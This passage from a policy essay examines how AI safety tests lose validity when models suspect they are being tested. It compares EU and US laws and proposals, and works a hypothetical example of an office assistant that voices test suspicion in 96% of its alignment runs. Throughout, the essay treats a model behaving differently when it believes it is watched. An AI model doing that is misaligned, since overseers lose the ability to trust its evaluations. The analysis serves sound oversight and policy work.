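A narrower burden of proof would be more practical. An employee, outside tester or regulator who questions a test would need only a good reason for doubt, such as the model repeatedly mentioning the test. The developer would then have to show that the result holds when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. It would have to prove only that the test supports the conclusion it drew, not that the model is safe in every respect.

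### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the combined rule. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before going ahead with a model, a signatory must determine that its systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control, are acceptable. The signatory must leave a safety margin for sources of error, including tests that fail to bring out a model's abilities and safeguards that someone bypasses. If the risks aren't acceptable, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

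Under the Code, doubt about a test should count against release. But the developer chooses the size of the margin and makes the determination. It could acknowledge that its model often suspects it is being tested, add a small margin and release the model.

American state laws require much less before a release. According to the think tank Brookings, California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before release, covering the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classes both, along with a similar Illinois law, as laws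 about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Neither California nor New York requires a model to pass a test or a developer to get permission. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states' most ambitious bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Still, California's SB 53 could help enforce the combined rule, because a large developer that put the six clauses in its published framework would break the law by ignoring them. The developer could avoid this by changing the framework, but it would have to do so publicly.

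Three federal proposals would go further, each setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act puts the burden on the developer, so an invalid test could leave the developer without the evidence it needs for approval.

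Three members of the House of Representatives published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the day before. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, said that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

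Most of those measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government would rely mainly on emergency orders, which the sponsors intend for serious and immediate dangers. A model that has passed a doubtful test is unlikely to count as one.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would instead put the burden of proof on the government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. To extend the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a written finding. The resulting order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. Each order would state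 the conditions for lifting it.

These limits protect developers from an official who acts on a hunch or neglects to lift an order. But if investigators still couldn't tell after 45 days whether the model was dangerous, the restriction would lapse, whereas under the combined rule a hold would begin.

| Law or proposal | Before release | What an invalid test would probably mean |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | A larger margin, which the developer chooses |
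| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer publishes its safety framework and a report on the model | Release can go ahead |
| MONITOR Act | The developer gets approval | The developer may lack the evidence it needs |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model against federal standards | It depends on the standards; for the first 18 months, release can usually go ahead |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The developer publishes a report; the largest developers also have an independent assessor | Release can go ahead unless other evidence shows an imminent danger |

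### Amodei's principles and the AI Futures Project's reply

Days before the MONITOR and SAFE AI texts appeared, Dario Amodei proposed five principles for federal law in the essay that announced Anthropic's delays. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

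Amodei would let the government block releases, training and internal use when a model poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

That is a broader power than Anthropic had proposed in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill under which the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. An invalid test could hardly prove an imminent risk of that size, but a regulator could reasonably argue that releasing a very capable model without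 a valid test was an unacceptable risk.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, but doesn't think liability is enough on its own. Liability would help with one problem in the earlier calculations, where a company that bore only a tenth of the harm would release a model even after a sound test had flagged it.

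To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model couldn't help develop later ones. Lotz reports that Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. A waiting period is a short hold on one internal use. It applies whatever the tests show, so it still works if a test is faulty, and it gives staff time to check whether the test was reliable.

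The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block models. But Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested decisions, because the science of risk assessment is so primitive.

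The group mainly objects that the measures are too weak. It estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. The 14-day version would delay full automation by about two weeks if Anthropic kept using it. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, so the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

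Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland responds that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary anyway. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

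The AI Futures Project also prefers the kind of law that Amodei ranks second, a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap doesn't require anyone to interpret a safety test, which helps when the tests are poor. But it slows harmless research as much as dangerous research, and it wouldn't affect an office assistant that is already finished and waiting for release. The combined rule is more useful in that case, provided somebody can eventually get better evidence.

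### A model that passes but suspects a test

Suppose the office-assistant company's next model does nothing wrong in 1,000 alignment scenarios. The company's limit is 2%, so the model passes. But in 960 of the runs, the model writes that it may be in a test, the same 96% rate that AISI found for an early version of Mythos 5.2.

The company's validity check uses only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. A pass counts only if these runs put the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour below 2%. Forty runs with no bad behaviour put the limit at about 7%, so the pass is void and the officer starts the 45-day investigation.

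Meanwhile, 200 early customers may use the assistant. It can open only the files it needs for each task, and it can't delete any log without asking. The investigators replay 2,000 tasks that real customers gave to an earlier model, with those customers' permission. The table shows how the rule applies to the model at each step, with three possible results from the replays.

| Stage | Evidence | What the rule requires |
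|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests | No bad results in 1,000 runs | Minimum safeguards |
| Validity check | Suspicion in 960 runs; the other 40 allow a rate of up to about 7% | No pass; early customers only; an investigation of up to 45 days |
| Replays, first possibility | Suspicion in 600 runs; no bad results in the other 1,400, so a rate of at most about 0.2% | Wider release in stages, with minimum safeguards |
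| Replays, second possibility | Suspicion in 600 runs; 42 bad results in the other 1,400, a rate of 3% | An immediate hold |
| Replays, third possibility | Suspicion in 1,920 runs; no bad results in the other 80 | A hold after day 45, unless better evidence arrives first |

The first two results are fairly clear. With 42 bad results in 1,400, even the lower end of the 95% interval is about 2.2%, above the company's limit. The third is awkward. The 80 clean replays and the original 40 runs together still allow a rate of up to about 2.5%, so the company has to withdraw the model from its early customers even though the model produced no bad results in 3,000 runs.

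A hold will seem unfair to the product team, and on the illustrative figures it does lose more than working safeguards would. If most new models showed as much evaluation awareness as this one, the company would face the same problem at nearly every launch. It could respond by building more realistic tests, which the clause is meant to encourage. It could also weaken the clause, which would benefit the people who would otherwise have to wait.

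About 30 more clean runs without suspicion would bring the upper limit below 2%. At a suspicion rate of 96%, that would take roughly 750 more replays, which the company could run in an afternoon. The extra replays would reduce the noise, but they would repeat the same bias if the model suspects a test without writing it down, or notices only the scenarios in which misbehaviour is tempting. Under the sixth clause, the officer should refuse to count them as new evidence and ask for a different kind, such as a comparison of the model's behaviour with and without signs of a test.

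Other decisions also require judgment. Nobody has established that 2% is the right limit for deleted logs, and a person or another model has to judge which sentences in a transcript express suspicion. Somebody also had to decide that 200 customers could safely use the assistant during the investigation. That was reasonable because the company keeps backups, but it would be reckless if the model might attack outside computers. Such a model should stay on hold until the investigation is over.

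The officer will be under the most pressure on day 45, because colleagues will want to hear that the question is settled before the hold starts on day 46. Anthropic's staff once felt similar pressure to conclude that a model was below the next threshold. The company can require an outside reviewer to agree before the officer closes an investigation, and publish both sets of reasons. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the replays were realistic enough.
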